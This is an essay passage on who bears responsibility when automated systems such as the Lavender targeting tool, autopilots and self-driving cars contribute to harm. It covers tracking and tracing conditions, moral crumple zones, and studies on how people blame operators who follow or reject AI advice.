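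The second is tracing, which requires at least one person who designed or used the system to be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may legitimately hold them responsible for its effects. This person need not be present at the attack. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but the responsibility traces back to the decision to drink before driving.

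Having a human in the loop does not guarantee that either condition is met, since that person may merely press a button when a light comes on. A weapon can also meet both conditions with no operator present at the attack. A weapon that meets both can still be used for evil. If a commander knowingly uses it for an unlawful attack and it does what the commander wants, it is under control and the commander is to blame.

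Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also describe a case in which nobody passes the tracing test, which they call a responsibility gap. The programmers know the system's limits but think its use is the commanders' responsibility. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the system because they lack training. The gap may be smaller than Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest, because somebody decided to give the commanders a weapon without training them to use it, and that person could be to blame for that decision.

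If officers' 20-second checks of the targets Lavender flagged mainly confirmed that the target was a man, as some Israeli officers said and the military disputes, they would have rejected a woman but approved a civilian man using a militant's old phone. The process would therefore fail the tracking test on the most important fact, whether the target was a militant.

The result of the tracing test depends on what the officer knew. An officer who knew that about one name in ten was wrong, and that their approval was the last check, understood enough to be blamed for approving names unread. An officer who had been told that analysts had verified every name might not have understood enough to be blamed. Responsibility would then trace to whoever knew the error rate and allowed such short checks. Someone would be to blame in either case, however quickly the officer approved the names.

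Twenty seconds can sometimes be enough. For example, an officer could meet both conditions by studying a building for an hour and then taking five seconds to confirm that nobody has walked in.

### The moral crumple zone

Blame can also fall on someone who had little control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares such a person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Here the nearest operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation rather than a person.

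Her first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the tank. The operators inferred from another reading that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. The presidential commission found systemic problems, but it also wrote that without "human failures" the accident would have been minor.

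The rules can produce the same result. Elish notes that under US regulations, an airliner's captain is directly responsible for the flight, while an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can officially have failed.

Operators do not always absorb the blame. When a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press and plaintiffs blamed the machine and its maker. Elish points out that the accidents became public only after months of inquiry had identified the fault. The operator is most likely to be blamed just after a dramatic accident, when people know who was at the controls but not how the system worked.

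An operator in a moral crumple zone may still deserve some blame. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software had misclassified her, and Uber's system had disabled the car's built-in automatic braking. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charging the safety driver. Investigators found that the driver had been looking at a phone. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver was careless, but Uber was also careless to rely on one bored person to catch its software's errors.

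A Patriot missile killed a US Navy pilot in 2003, and an Army board wanted a Patriot officer reprimanded. This is a clearer military example because the officer had not meant to fire and the Army had trained crews to trust the system.

### Whom do people blame?

Medicine provides the most direct evidence on whether people blame an operator more for following bad advice or for rejecting good advice. In a 2006 study, Pezzo and Pezzo asked 166 medical students and 154 undergraduates to judge a doctor whose decision had turned out badly. Participants blamed the doctor less for following a computer's advice than for rejecting it. They blamed a doctor who rejected the advice about as much as one who had not used a computer.

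In a 2025 experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, 1,334 US adults acted as jurors judging a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. For the brain bleed, 73% sided with the patient if an AI had found the problem, but only 50% did if the AI had missed it too. For the cancer, the figures were 79% and 64%. Participants were more willing to excuse the same mistake when the AI had also made it.

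The content of the advice can also matter. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave 2,000 US adults a case in which a doctor's treatment decision harmed a patient. When an AI recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor less liable for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When the AI recommended an unusual treatment, rejecting the advice and giving standard care did not similarly reduce the doctor's liability.

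Awad and colleagues (2020) asked people about crashes in cars that a human and a machine controlled together. If only one had made an error, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. If both had, participants blamed the machine less than the human. This fits Elish's account, because an operator who fails to correct a machine has also made an error.

Evidence about military cases is less direct. Kneer and Christen (2024) gave people in the United States, Japan and Germany a version of Sparrow's aircraft case. Many were willing to hold the machine morally responsible, and they partly excused the humans. Perhaps people excuse a commander whose weapon chose its own target but not an operator who was there to stop the weapon. All these studies used written scenarios, and a military board might judge differently from the public.

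If officers expect to be judged as the doctors were, they have a reason to approve doubtful strikes. Suppose a wrong strike does 20 times as much harm as stopping a right one. By the earlier threshold formula, an officer should stop a strike if the chance that it is wrong exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. But if the officer expects twice as much blame for wrongly stopping a strike as for wrongly approving one, approving is safer for their career unless that chance exceeds two thirds, or about 67%. An officer who follows this incentive will approve strikes they should stop when the chance of error is between 5% and 67%.

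People are blamed for mistakes only if someone discovers them, which can lower the self-protective threshold. If every wrong strike is discovered but only one in ten wrongful vetoes is, the threshold falls from 67% to about 17%, still more than three times as high as it should be. A commander who wants more targets may also resent every veto, including the correct ones.
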